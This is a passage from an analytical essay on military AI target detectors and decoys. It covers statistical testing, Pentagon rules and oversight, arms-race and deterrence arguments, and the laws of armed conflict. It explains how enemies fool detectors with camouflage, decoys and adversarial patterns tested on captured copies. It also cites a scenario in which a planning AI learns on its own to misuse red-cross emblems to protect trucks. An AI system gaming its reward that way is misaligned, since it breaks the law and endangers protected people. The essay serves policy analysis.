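n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The table applies this to a detector that finds 90% of vehicles, used in an attack on 10 vehicles among 90 decoys. The last column assumes that the true rate is the worst rate consistent with the trials.

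| Trials with no decoy accepted | 95% upper bound on acceptance rate | Share of strikes on real vehicles at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 51% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 77% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

Thirty perfect results look impressive, but they can't rule out a detector that wastes half its strikes.

To show that a detector accepts fewer than 1% of decoys, testers need 299 trials if it accepts none, 473 if it accepts one, and 628 if it accepts two. Good detectors will often fail the 299-trial test. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

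Those 300 or so trials cover one kind of decoy in one set of conditions. Five kinds of decoy, five distances and four combinations of light and weather make 100 cases, which would take 30,000 trials, or 600 days at 50 flights a day. Spreading 300 flights evenly over the 100 cases would take only six days, and if there were no errors, the result would show that the average error rate for that mix is below 1%. But each case would get only three flights, and three flights without an error rule out only error rates above 63%. Testers can reduce the number of trials by assuming that results change smoothly, so that a detector that rejects a decoy at 100 and 300 metres also rejects it at 200. That assumption would be wrong if the detector failed suddenly at one distance.

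The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same flight are not. Ten passes over a decoy with 30 frames each give 300 pictures. If half the variation in scores is between passes rather than between frames within a pass, a standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 19 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then around 15% instead of 1%. If all ten passes were over the same inflatable tank, the result may not hold even for another tank of the same model.

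None of this arithmetic covers new kinds of decoy. Suppose a detector rejects all ten kinds that its developer kept out of training. If the enemy's next design were a random draw from the same pool, the chance that it fools the detector could still be as high as 26%. But an enemy doesn't choose at random, and it can test designs on a captured copy of the detector. If one design in ten fools the detector and the enemy tests ten, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, and it can then build only that one.

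### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes the use of force against an object that operators did not intend to attack, which seems to cover a strike on a decoy.

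The directive doesn't specify a maximum acceptance rate or a number of trials, so "sufficient confidence" could mean 30 trials without an error or 3,000, depending on who approves the test plan and how serious a mistake would be.

Testers have to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data, as they would need to when a decoy that nobody has seen before appears. This measures R from the earlier repainting model, the time from a new pattern's first appearance to a retrained detector on the drones. An army can measure most of R in peacetime by giving its developers pictures of an unfamiliar decoy and timing them. Software changes made after a weapon's first operational tests also need testing to check that they haven't damaged critical safety features.

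Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They need a new review if the enemy's expected countermeasures turn out to differ substantially from those considered in the first review. Partly autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defensive ones, such as guns that protect a base against incoming missiles. An American version of the Hornet whose operator picked every truck to attack would therefore skip the senior review but still need the realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but as written, the waiver doesn't extend to the separate section on testing.

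Much therefore depends on which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated, not replaced. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't easily check how officials apply the definitions.

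On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The 90 days ran out in early September, and no revised text appears to be public, so it isn't clear which of these aims will shape the testing rules.

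In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision compressed testing. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians, because the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such an incident. To reveal this weakness, a trial would have to do more than count shots wasted on decoys. The team playing the enemy would have to try to make a friendly truck or a school bus look like a target.

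British and NATO rules are similarly general. The British defence ministry's JSP 936, published in November 2024, requires teams to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy calls for shared testing and evaluation arrangements across the alliance. Both leave it to the people who run each programme to choose the decoys and set the pass mark.

### Who does the checking

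In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work. In December 2024 it issued a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that removed most of the office's staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines the effects.

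Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that the number had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The article also reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. That drop overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some of the programmes had finished testing or ended. But the cuts also abolished the directorate that covered emerging technologies, and the remaining staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which matters for judging jamming and spoofing.

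New drones may bypass the office. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast Pentagon procurement route. The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The directive's testing rules apply to every route, but a service that tests its own weapon has a stake in the result. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) highlights GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify any case in which this had already happened.

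A second GAO report, from October 2026, covers AI directly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations, which means those teams had at least looked for them. It is more worrying that three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, when new decoys appear. The division that teaches project teams about the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

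### Accuracy or cost per target?

Hegseth has said that the Pentagon intends to take more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues more fully for a similar trade. He argues that Western procurement rewards accuracy and reliability in controlled tests, when it should also reward low cost per effect, quick changes in the field and fast production. Western programmes typically take five to ten years, he writes, while adversaries adapt in six to 18 months.

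Cost per effect is the total cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results in battle. In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, and a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one costs $30,000 per target. Both figures are too low, because the example assumes that every munition succeeds and leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles.

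The measure is accurate only if strikes on vehicles are confirmed correctly, and decoys that fool the detector can also distort that count. If the munition carries detector A and faces three decoys for every vehicle, only a third of its strikes hit vehicles, and the true cost is $90,000 per vehicle. An army that judges by video may count the burning decoys as vehicles and still report $30,000.

Ruzic's main example is the Russian Lancet, which had about 2,800 recorded strikes by mid-2024 and, according to Russia, a hit rate of 77.7%. He acknowledges that secrecy limits outside checks on failures. If the count left out half of the misses, the true rate would be 64%, and if it left out four in five, 41%. Even a correct hit rate would be weak evidence of the detector's quality, because nobody outside Russia has established how many hits depended on software.

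His argument about speed is more convincing. Suppose retraining takes one week, testing the new version takes another two, and the enemy changes the paint on its trucks every six weeks. The extra testing then raises the share of time that the paint protects the trucks from 17% to 50%. Combat also supplies an enemy with its own ideas, which a test range can't. Ruzic proposes permanent agreements to test weapons with allies at war, and ethical review boards that decide within 72 hours. Ukraine already invites foreign manufacturers to test weapons there through the Test in Ukraine programme.

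But cost per effect can favour a dangerous setting. Suppose 100 single-use drones cost $6,000 each. At a high confidence threshold, they destroy 40 vehicles and hit 2 wrong objects, for $15,000 per vehicle. At a low threshold, they destroy 60 vehicles and hit 30 wrong objects, for $10,000 per vehicle. The cheaper setting hits 15 times as many wrong objects, and some could be houses or friendly trucks. Cost per effect leaves out these errors, so only a separate accuracy test would show the problem. Ruzic wants his measures to be used alongside technical accuracy, although he calls cost per effect the "primary" one.

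An army could keep a strict limit on mistakes and still work faster. Developers can run a retrained detector overnight on stored pictures of civilian vehicles, friendly vehicles and every known decoy, and hold back any version that does worse than the last. They can then focus test flights on what has changed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly through repeated rounds of testing, which suggests that thorough testing can be spread across development instead of left to one slow phase at the end.

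Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026, the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat results to decide which autonomous systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions can mislead when each drone gets only a few attempts. If 20 equally good designs each make 10 attacks with a 50% chance of success, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them scores 8 or more. A buyer who trusted that score would expect a success rate of at least 80% from a drone that succeeds half the time. Retesting the winner against decoys from a team that had no part in the competition would expose most of that luck.

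### Better than whose?

An army that has done all this knows something about its own detectors. To know whether they are better than the enemy's, it also has to estimate how the enemy's detectors perform. It can't test both on the same pictures because the enemy's software and training data are secret. Even that test would not be enough, because each side's detectors face the other side's decoys. The comparison therefore depends on both sides' detectors and decoys, and an army can freely examine only its own.

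Suppose each side has 10 vehicles and 30 decoys, and each side's detector finds 90% of the other's vehicles. From tests and guesses, the army estimates that its own detector mistakes 5% to 20% of enemy decoys for vehicles, and that the enemy's detector mistakes 10% to 60% of the army's decoys for vehicles. Between 60% and 86% of the army's drone strikes would then be on real vehicles, compared with 33% to 75% of the enemy's. The army's share could be anywhere from 20% lower than the enemy's to 2.6 times as high.

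If engineers can read the software on a captured drone, they can narrow the second range, but only for that version of the software. That version may be months old, and the drone may be only one of many enemy models. Narrowing the first range requires good examples of the enemy's decoys, and the best decoys are those nobody has recognised yet. An enemy can also keep its best decoys in storage until a war starts.

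Combat results are a poor substitute for these tests. A side may hit more vehicles because it has better detectors, more drones, better pilots or weaker jamming against it, and loss figures don't separate these causes. Both sides also choose which videos to publish. Even after Kosovo, with investigators on the ground, counts of destroyed tanks differed by a factor of more than six. Beskrestnov bases his judgement that Russia is ahead in drones that choose their own targets on captured hardware and what he has seen of its use. This is better evidence than propaganda, but it doesn't measure how often either side's detectors are right.

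Neither side can easily correct the other's estimate. Publishing how often a detector accepts each kind of decoy as a real target would tell the enemy which decoys to build, and publishing only the good results would convince nobody. A government judging its chances in a war may therefore have precise figures for its own detectors against old decoys, but little more than guesses about everything else.

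## Does the contest between detectors and decoys feed arms races or make war more likely?

Those guesses matter most before a war, when a government decides whether to strike, negotiate or wait. Analysts disagree about how AI will affect that decision. Some expect sensors and software to expose forces that could once hide safely, including nuclear missiles, and so give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Others expect AI to help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches.

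### If nothing can hide

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.

The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* describes three ways to protect an arsenal. A state can put its missiles in reinforced silos, move and hide them, or build so many that some will survive. Better accuracy has made silos much less safe. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the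 2017 rate.

Countries have also cut their arsenals since the Cold War, so they rely more on hiding the weapons they have left. Lieber and Press think hiding is also getting harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Today the United States has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it can process their data much faster. Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge.

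Others give AI a larger role. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, who worries that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, could make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. He also quotes the scholar James Johnson, who thinks AI could make hunting for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

A country that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to use them early. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the view that smaller nuclear states have incentives to "go early and go massively" in a crisis. Lieber and Press advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They consider arms racing "nearly inevitable" because the United States will build the same sensors and precise weapons for conventional war anyway.

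But a disarming strike requires an extremely good search. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives. For a 90% chance of destroying all 20, the attacker needs a 99.5% chance against each. Showing a failure rate that low would take about 600 trials without an error, by the three-divided-by-trials rule. An attacker might get some of this evidence by tracking the launchers in peacetime. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. But peacetime tracking wouldn't reveal decoys held back for a war.

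A country with only five launchers is more exposed, because the attacker needs only a 98% chance of destroying each one. These figures also assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would be false if breaking one code revealed every launcher's position.

Some analysts argue that even a vulnerable arsenal will deter, because a small chance of retaliation is enough, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press have no technically valid basis for their claim about American missile submarines. This objection doesn't address much of Lieber and Press's argument, because they worry mainly about weaker countries and expect the most powerful ones to be able to keep survivable forces.

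An attack on tanks or air-defence batteries can be worthwhile without destroying all of them. An army that destroys 60% in the first hour gains a large advantage, even if the rest shoot back. So if better sensors make striking first more attractive, they will probably do so in conventional war well before they do so in nuclear war.

### If AI also helps the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has made the best-known case for the other side. American commanders have predicted near-perfect knowledge of the battlefield since the 1990s. In 1996 the Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Drone crews in Ukraine still hide from each other now that that period has ended.

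Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that armies have underused deception because they planned it haphazardly, and that AI could make it systematic. In one technique, a neural network makes fake pictures, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Geist and Blumenthal think a similar method could produce false sensor signatures of military targets and design confusing scenes that neither people nor software can interpret. An army would then build these scenes out of decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment.

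They call such automated planners "fog of war machines". According to ScienceBlog's account of RAND's 2026 report, such a planner would also move troops when no satellite was overhead and sometimes deliberately reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

Geist and Blumenthal, like Lin, expect the hider to know its own equipment better than the enemy, which has to work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false observations. The RAND report also repeats Geist's point about the computing time needed to combine data from many sensors. Approximate methods are faster, but Lin points out that they rely on simplifying assumptions and may be far off when those assumptions are wrong. A hider can try to create conditions in which the assumptions fail.

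This reasoning has a gap, because the second network, which spots fakes, has to stand in for the enemy's detector, which the hider rarely has. Adversarial patterns computed on a substitute network often fail for the same reason. Even with a convincing image, soldiers still have to build a decoy with the right shape and heat, unless the hider can feed false images directly into the enemy's data.

Lin makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on AI. If one country deploys new sensors to find another's missiles, the second country will try to counter them. Countries responded to missile defences by adding decoys and putting several warheads on each ballistic missile, and bomber crews responded to radar by flying low, jamming it and dropping chaff.

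This history is good evidence that countries respond, but not that every response works or makes anyone safer. The first Polaris decoys were too small for Soviet radars to notice. Putting several warheads on one missile makes it a more valuable target, which increases the reward for striking first. And a poor country may take years to respond, leaving its missiles vulnerable in the meantime.

Geist developed his argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), the book that Lin reviewed. According to Insight Turkey's review of the book, he expects states to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". The reviewer complains that Geist says little about South Asia or the Middle East. The omission matters because a country with few launchers has the least room for error when it hides them.

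RAND's 2026 report supports Geist's thesis. Burdette and colleagues doubt that better sensors and faster software will clear the fog of war, and say it may even get thicker. Among other things, they advise the American military to use AI for deception and mass. But Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it isn't an independent check on his thesis.

Nobody has tested either position in a war between nuclear powers, and nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a fog-of-war machine. Geist's conclusion seems more likely for a large force of mobile launchers, because the hider has to keep only a few launchers hidden while the attacker has to find nearly all of them. His argument is much weaker for missiles in silos, because the enemy already knows where they are.

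### What decoys push the other side to do

Decoys and camouflage could push an enemy to collect more data, add sensors, buy more munitions, change its confidence thresholds or reduce human checking. The evidence for these responses varies widely.

The best-documented step in the cycle is the first, in which armies prepare to fool AI. Russia's striped trucks are one example. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's army teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an enemy's systems. Its leaders also train their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong.

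Defense One (2025) names Chinese companies that sell products to deceive sensors. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, and JX Gauss advertises full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The companies evidently see a market, but their advertisements don't prove that the products fool a modern detector.

There is also good evidence that armies are collecting more data. Ukraine has millions of labelled frames, and recent Chinese guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data. Deception may be one cause, but developers would want more pictures even if the enemy had no decoys. The cycle of repainting and retraining more closely fits an arms race between detectors and decoys, but the only claim that it is under way comes from officials who gave no details.

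Most of the published material on adding sensors to counter decoys is advice. An earlier RAND report found that combining data from different kinds of sensors can reduce the risk from adversarial attacks, but no army seems to have said publicly that decoys led it to add a sensor to a weapon.

The need for more munitions is clearest in air defence, where defenders who can't tell Russia's unarmed drones from armed ones have to shoot at both. But Ukraine would have needed cheap interceptors against armed Shaheds anyway, so decoys explain only part of the demand.

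The contest between detectors and decoys could lead armies to raise or lower their detection thresholds, but this is conjecture. A decoy gets a high score from the detector, so an army short of drones has a reason to raise its threshold and attack only the most convincing objects. Camouflage lowers the scores of real vehicles, so an army that keeps missing them has a reason to lower its threshold, which is more dangerous for civilians. No army publishes its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether either change has happened.

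No published evidence shows that decoys have led armies to do less human checking. The documented reason for removing people from the final seconds of an attack is jamming. Decoys are a reason to keep people involved, since a person may notice clues that the software misses. But decoys also give people more objects to check, and an army in a hurry might skip the check, particularly if it believed that the enemy had already done so.

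This last fear comes up often in discussions of military AI. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors let machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a security dilemma. One state automates to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and automates too, and both may end up with less control over a war.

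Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, also worries about rushed testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so testing can be dangerously rushed even without pressure from a foreign competitor.

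Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. His remarks and the staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office are evidence that the department is accepting more risk to move faster, but not that anyone has lowered a weapon's threshold or removed an operator.

### Why hidden quality could start a war

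*Drone Wars Endgame*, an online essay about autonomous armies, raises another worry, that wars often start when the two sides don't know which is stronger. Scharre made this argument more carefully in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He said a government can count an enemy's ships and tanks and decide not to fight, but it can hardly tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. He added that people tend to overestimate AI, as some Tesla drivers did before fatal crashes, so a government might wrongly believe that its AI guarantees victory.

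Ignorance alone doesn't explain a war, though, because both sides could save lives and money by comparing their strength and settling. The political scientist James Fearon examined why they sometimes don't in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". Suppose countries A and B dispute a province, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Each country's costs of fighting are measured as a percentage of the province's value.

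least A would accept = A's chance of winning − A's cost

most B would concede = A's chance of winning + B's cost

Suppose A and B dispute a province, A has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the province by fighting. A would accept any share above 40%, and B would concede any share up to 60%. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives A between 40% and 60% to a war.

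Now suppose that B has a secret. Its decoys are either poor or good against A's detectors, and only B knows which. With made-up numbers:

| | B's decoys are poor | B's decoys are good |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 70% | 30% |
| What war is worth to A after costs | 60% | 20% |
| Most B would concede | 80% | 40% |

If A demands 40% of the province, B agrees whether its decoys are good or poor. If A demands 80%, B agrees only if its decoys are poor. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 20% of the province to A. If A thinks good and poor decoys are equally likely, demanding 80% is worth (80% + 20%) / 2, or 50% on average, which is more than 40%. So A demands 80% and accepts an even chance of war, although neither side has reasoned incorrectly.

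B could prevent the war by convincing A that B's decoys are good. But a country with poor decoys would make the same claim, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon calls this an incentive to misrepresent. B could prove its claim by showing the decoys, but A could then photograph them and retrain its detectors. Tanks, by contrast, are just as strong after a country parades them through its capital. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, makes the related point that secrecy makes it especially hard to deter an enemy by revealing what military AI can do.

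The usual reply is that a government unsure of its chances will be careful. In the example, this depends on the cost of war. If war costs each side 50% of the province's value, B would concede 80% with good decoys and all of it with poor ones. A could demand everything, but if B refused, the war would leave A 20% worse off than if it had never claimed the province. Demanding everything is now worth (100% − 20%) / 2, or 40%, on average, while a demand for 80% is certain to succeed, so A demands 80% and there is no war.

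So the same secret can lead to war when leaders expect small losses from fighting and have no such effect when they expect large ones. This supports the optimists about nuclear deterrence, since few prizes are worth a small chance of losing a city. It offers less reassurance about border clashes between drones, where leaders may expect to lose few soldiers.

The danger that Lieber and Press describe also fits Fearon's account. Suppose each side would win 80% of the time if it struck first, and values its losses from fighting at 10% of the province. Each would then insist on at least 70% of the province, which no division can give both. If good decoys cut the first striker's chance to 55%, each side would settle for 45%, and a deal becomes possible again. Decoys can therefore remove one cause of war by making a first strike less attractive, but add another by making each side's strength harder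 to judge.

Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge this drawback. They foresee "a deception-dominant world in which countries can no longer gauge that balance" between attack and defence, and they expect this to make governments more nervous. Even honest attempts to build trust would suffer, because each side would suspect the other of showing it a fake.

AI might also help governments judge an enemy's capabilities and intentions more accurately, which Lonergan thinks would help deterrence if the algorithms are reliable. Scharre gives the example of early 2022, when American intelligence and satellite pictures showed Russia preparing to invade Ukraine, and Washington shared the evidence with its allies. The warning made surprise harder, but Russia invaded anyway. The evidence couldn't show how well Ukraine would fight, which Russia seriously misjudged.

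Scharre also points to the static front lines in Ukraine, where soldiers say that drones overhead detect any large group preparing an assault. Better sensors help the defenders there, because attackers have to gather and move while defenders can stay under cover. This is evidence against the idea that being able to find targets always favors whoever attacks first, although it comes from a war that had already started.

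Fearon's argument shows how secret detectors or decoys could cause a war, but none of this shows that they have. The previous section's ranges suggest that the uncertainty is large. It is unclear how much a better detector changes a country's chance of winning a war, as opposed to the number of vehicles it hits. If it changes that chance by only a few percentage points, other uncertainties, such as whether allies will help, would probably matter more.

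### A race without a large budget

Scharre objects to calling any of this an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%.

Military AI spending was far too small to cause that. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that in a year would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the whole budget's growth. In 2025, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1%. He describes a competition to adopt the technology, in which the military that works out how to use it best may win, rather than the one that gets it first.

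There is good evidence that the American military has adopted AI. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that it used AI to help plan operations and prioritise targets in its war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets. But that software was for planners, so its use is only weak evidence about detectors on weapons.

His objection is a good one against the claim that rivals are spending ruinous sums on military AI. It is weaker against the claim that better detectors lead to better decoys and vice versa, because retraining and repainting both cost little.

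Scharre mentions a broader meaning of "arms race" from biology, where two species keep adapting to each other. One of biologists' standard examples is camouflage against detection. Scharre applies the idea to a race in speed between armies, but it fits painted trucks and retrained detectors even better. The contest can continue without either side gaining a lasting advantage.

If one army repaints its vehicles and the other updates its software in response, the contest only wastes some labour. It becomes harmful when the changes make war worse for everyone. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Both sides' soldiers suffered more, and neither side gained much. The result would be similar if autonomous weapons attacked more civilian trucks because military trucks had started to look like them.

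An inflatable tank can't attack anyone, but a country that can use decoys to hide its defences can also use them to hide preparations for an attack. In 1944, British deception led Germany to expect the Allied landing near Calais instead of in Normandy. A neighbour that sees a hundred tanks and suspects that most are rubber still has to consider that they may be real, or that the real ones are somewhere else.

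### The same chips on both sides

The gap between two countries' detectors might shrink if both use the same technology, and the hardware is already largely shared. Russia's V2U and Molniya, for example, run on Nvidia's civilian Jetson modules. Lonergan notes that private companies produce most AI innovations and that the technology has both civilian and military uses. Popular detectors such as YOLO11 are free to download, so a government no longer needs its own research institute to get started.

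Data is harder to share. Free detectors do poorly on small military vehicles without further training, and a country at peace has little footage like Ukraine's. But Stein's camouflage experiment suggests that a few hundred pictures can be enough to tell types apart at close range. An army that starts late could probably catch up quickly on easy targets but would likely remain behind on small, distant or disguised ones.

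In Fearon's terms, a much smaller gap in decoy quality would make secrets less dangerous, because A would have no reason to gamble on a high demand even if neither side revealed anything. If A's chance of winning were 55% against poor decoys and 45% against good ones, with costs of 10% for each side, B would concede up to 65% with poor decoys and 55% with good ones. Demanding 65% would get A that share if the decoys were poor and a war worth 35% if they were good, which averages 50% if the two are equally likely. A would do better with the safe demand for 55%.

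Two drones with the same Jetson module can have very different decoy acceptance rates if only one developer has trained its detector on decoys, so common hardware could mislead a government into thinking that the two detectors perform about equally well. General measures of national strength in AI, such as counts of researchers or computer chips, wouldn't show whether a detector can tell a tank from a heated balloon. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* also finds so little agreement on which statistics matter that people can select figures to support any story they like.

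Decoy builders can also test their designs on publicly available detectors. If several armies build their detectors from the same neural network, a decoy that fools one detector is more likely to fool the others.

Cheap, shared technology also lets countries that could never have afforded a cruise missile programme enter the contest. Scharre thinks this benefits smaller states and groups relative to larger ones, citing Ukraine's explosive drone boats. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on them and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. He is unsure whether this will lead to more wars. But more pairs of rivals will have to judge each other's detectors and decoys, many with far less intelligence to go on than Russia and the United States have.

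## What could law and arms control do about weapons that can be deceived?

The Turkish outlet Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack only fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The rule of precautions requires whoever plans an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians.

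Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out all three rules. Russia and Ukraine have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. Most governments still regard the core rules as binding on everyone. None of the rules contains a number, so a commander can't use them to determine whether a confidence score of 0.7 is enough or how many civilian trucks a detector may mistake for military ones.

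### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of the protocol allows ruses, and its examples include camouflage and decoys. Inflatable tanks, tyres on a bomber's wings and stripes on an army truck are therefore lawful in themselves. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means winning the enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection and then betraying that trust. Soldiers commit perfidy if they dress as civilians to get close to a checkpoint and then open fire. A separate article bans misuse of the red cross emblem, even if no attack follows.

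An army truck painted as a bakery van is a borderline case of perfidy. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the article's examples, but a driver who only delivers shells doesn't kill or capture anyone through the disguise, so the ban probably doesn't cover him. The disguise still endangers real bakery vans, because the enemy may start attacking them.

It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines soldiers whose sunglasses make a detector label them as civilians or Red Cross staff. If the weapon is an extension of its user's will, the soldiers have deceived the user. Kwik prefers to read the ban on perfidy as covering only the deception of people, since software follows its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the label and calls off the strike. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures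 in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), he adds that the soldiers may not know which label they triggered, only that the weapon ignored them.

Kwik's reading would give developers a reason to stop programming autonomous weapons to respect the "Red Cross" label, because soldiers could lawfully exploit it against those weapons. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, Kwik and Wiese (2025) ask whether software could learn such tricks by itself. A planning program rewarded only for keeping trucks intact might learn to mark them with red crosses, unless someone had ruled that out.

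### A painted truck on a shared road

Suppose a drone that chooses its own targets searches a road used by soldiers and civilians. It attacks the vehicle with the highest score, if that score is at least 0.6. A green army truck would score 0.90, and a civilian truck of the same make would score 0.65. The army paints stripes on its truck, which lowers the truck's score to 0.40. The drone hits the civilian truck and kills the driver.

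The stripes changed which vehicle the drone hit, but the civilian truck's score was above the threshold before anyone painted them. If the truck had been alone on the road, the drone would have attacked it even without the stripes. With a threshold of 0.7, the drone would have attacked neither vehicle.

The side that launched the drone is therefore the first that must answer for the death. Kwik notes that an attacker has to allow for what the enemy can foreseeably do, and photographs of striped trucks have been public since May 2026. A commander who knew that civilians used the road, and that the detector confused their trucks with military ones, probably failed to take the required precautions. If good tests had suggested that the detector rarely made this mistake, the strike might be a lawful error. A war crime generally requires a wilful attack, so a badly chosen threshold may not be enough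 to convict anyone, though the state can still be responsible for a breach.

Whether the painters share responsibility depends on how much influence they had over the weapon. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, someone who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use to the extent of that control. Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, cites this rule in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris in July 2026. He thinks that merely misdirecting a weapon away from friendly forces is much harder to call an attack. He compares deceiving a weapon to the Allies' use of dummy parachutists, which they dropped over inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day. He also warns that treating deception as control could relieve the side that fired of its duty to take precautions.

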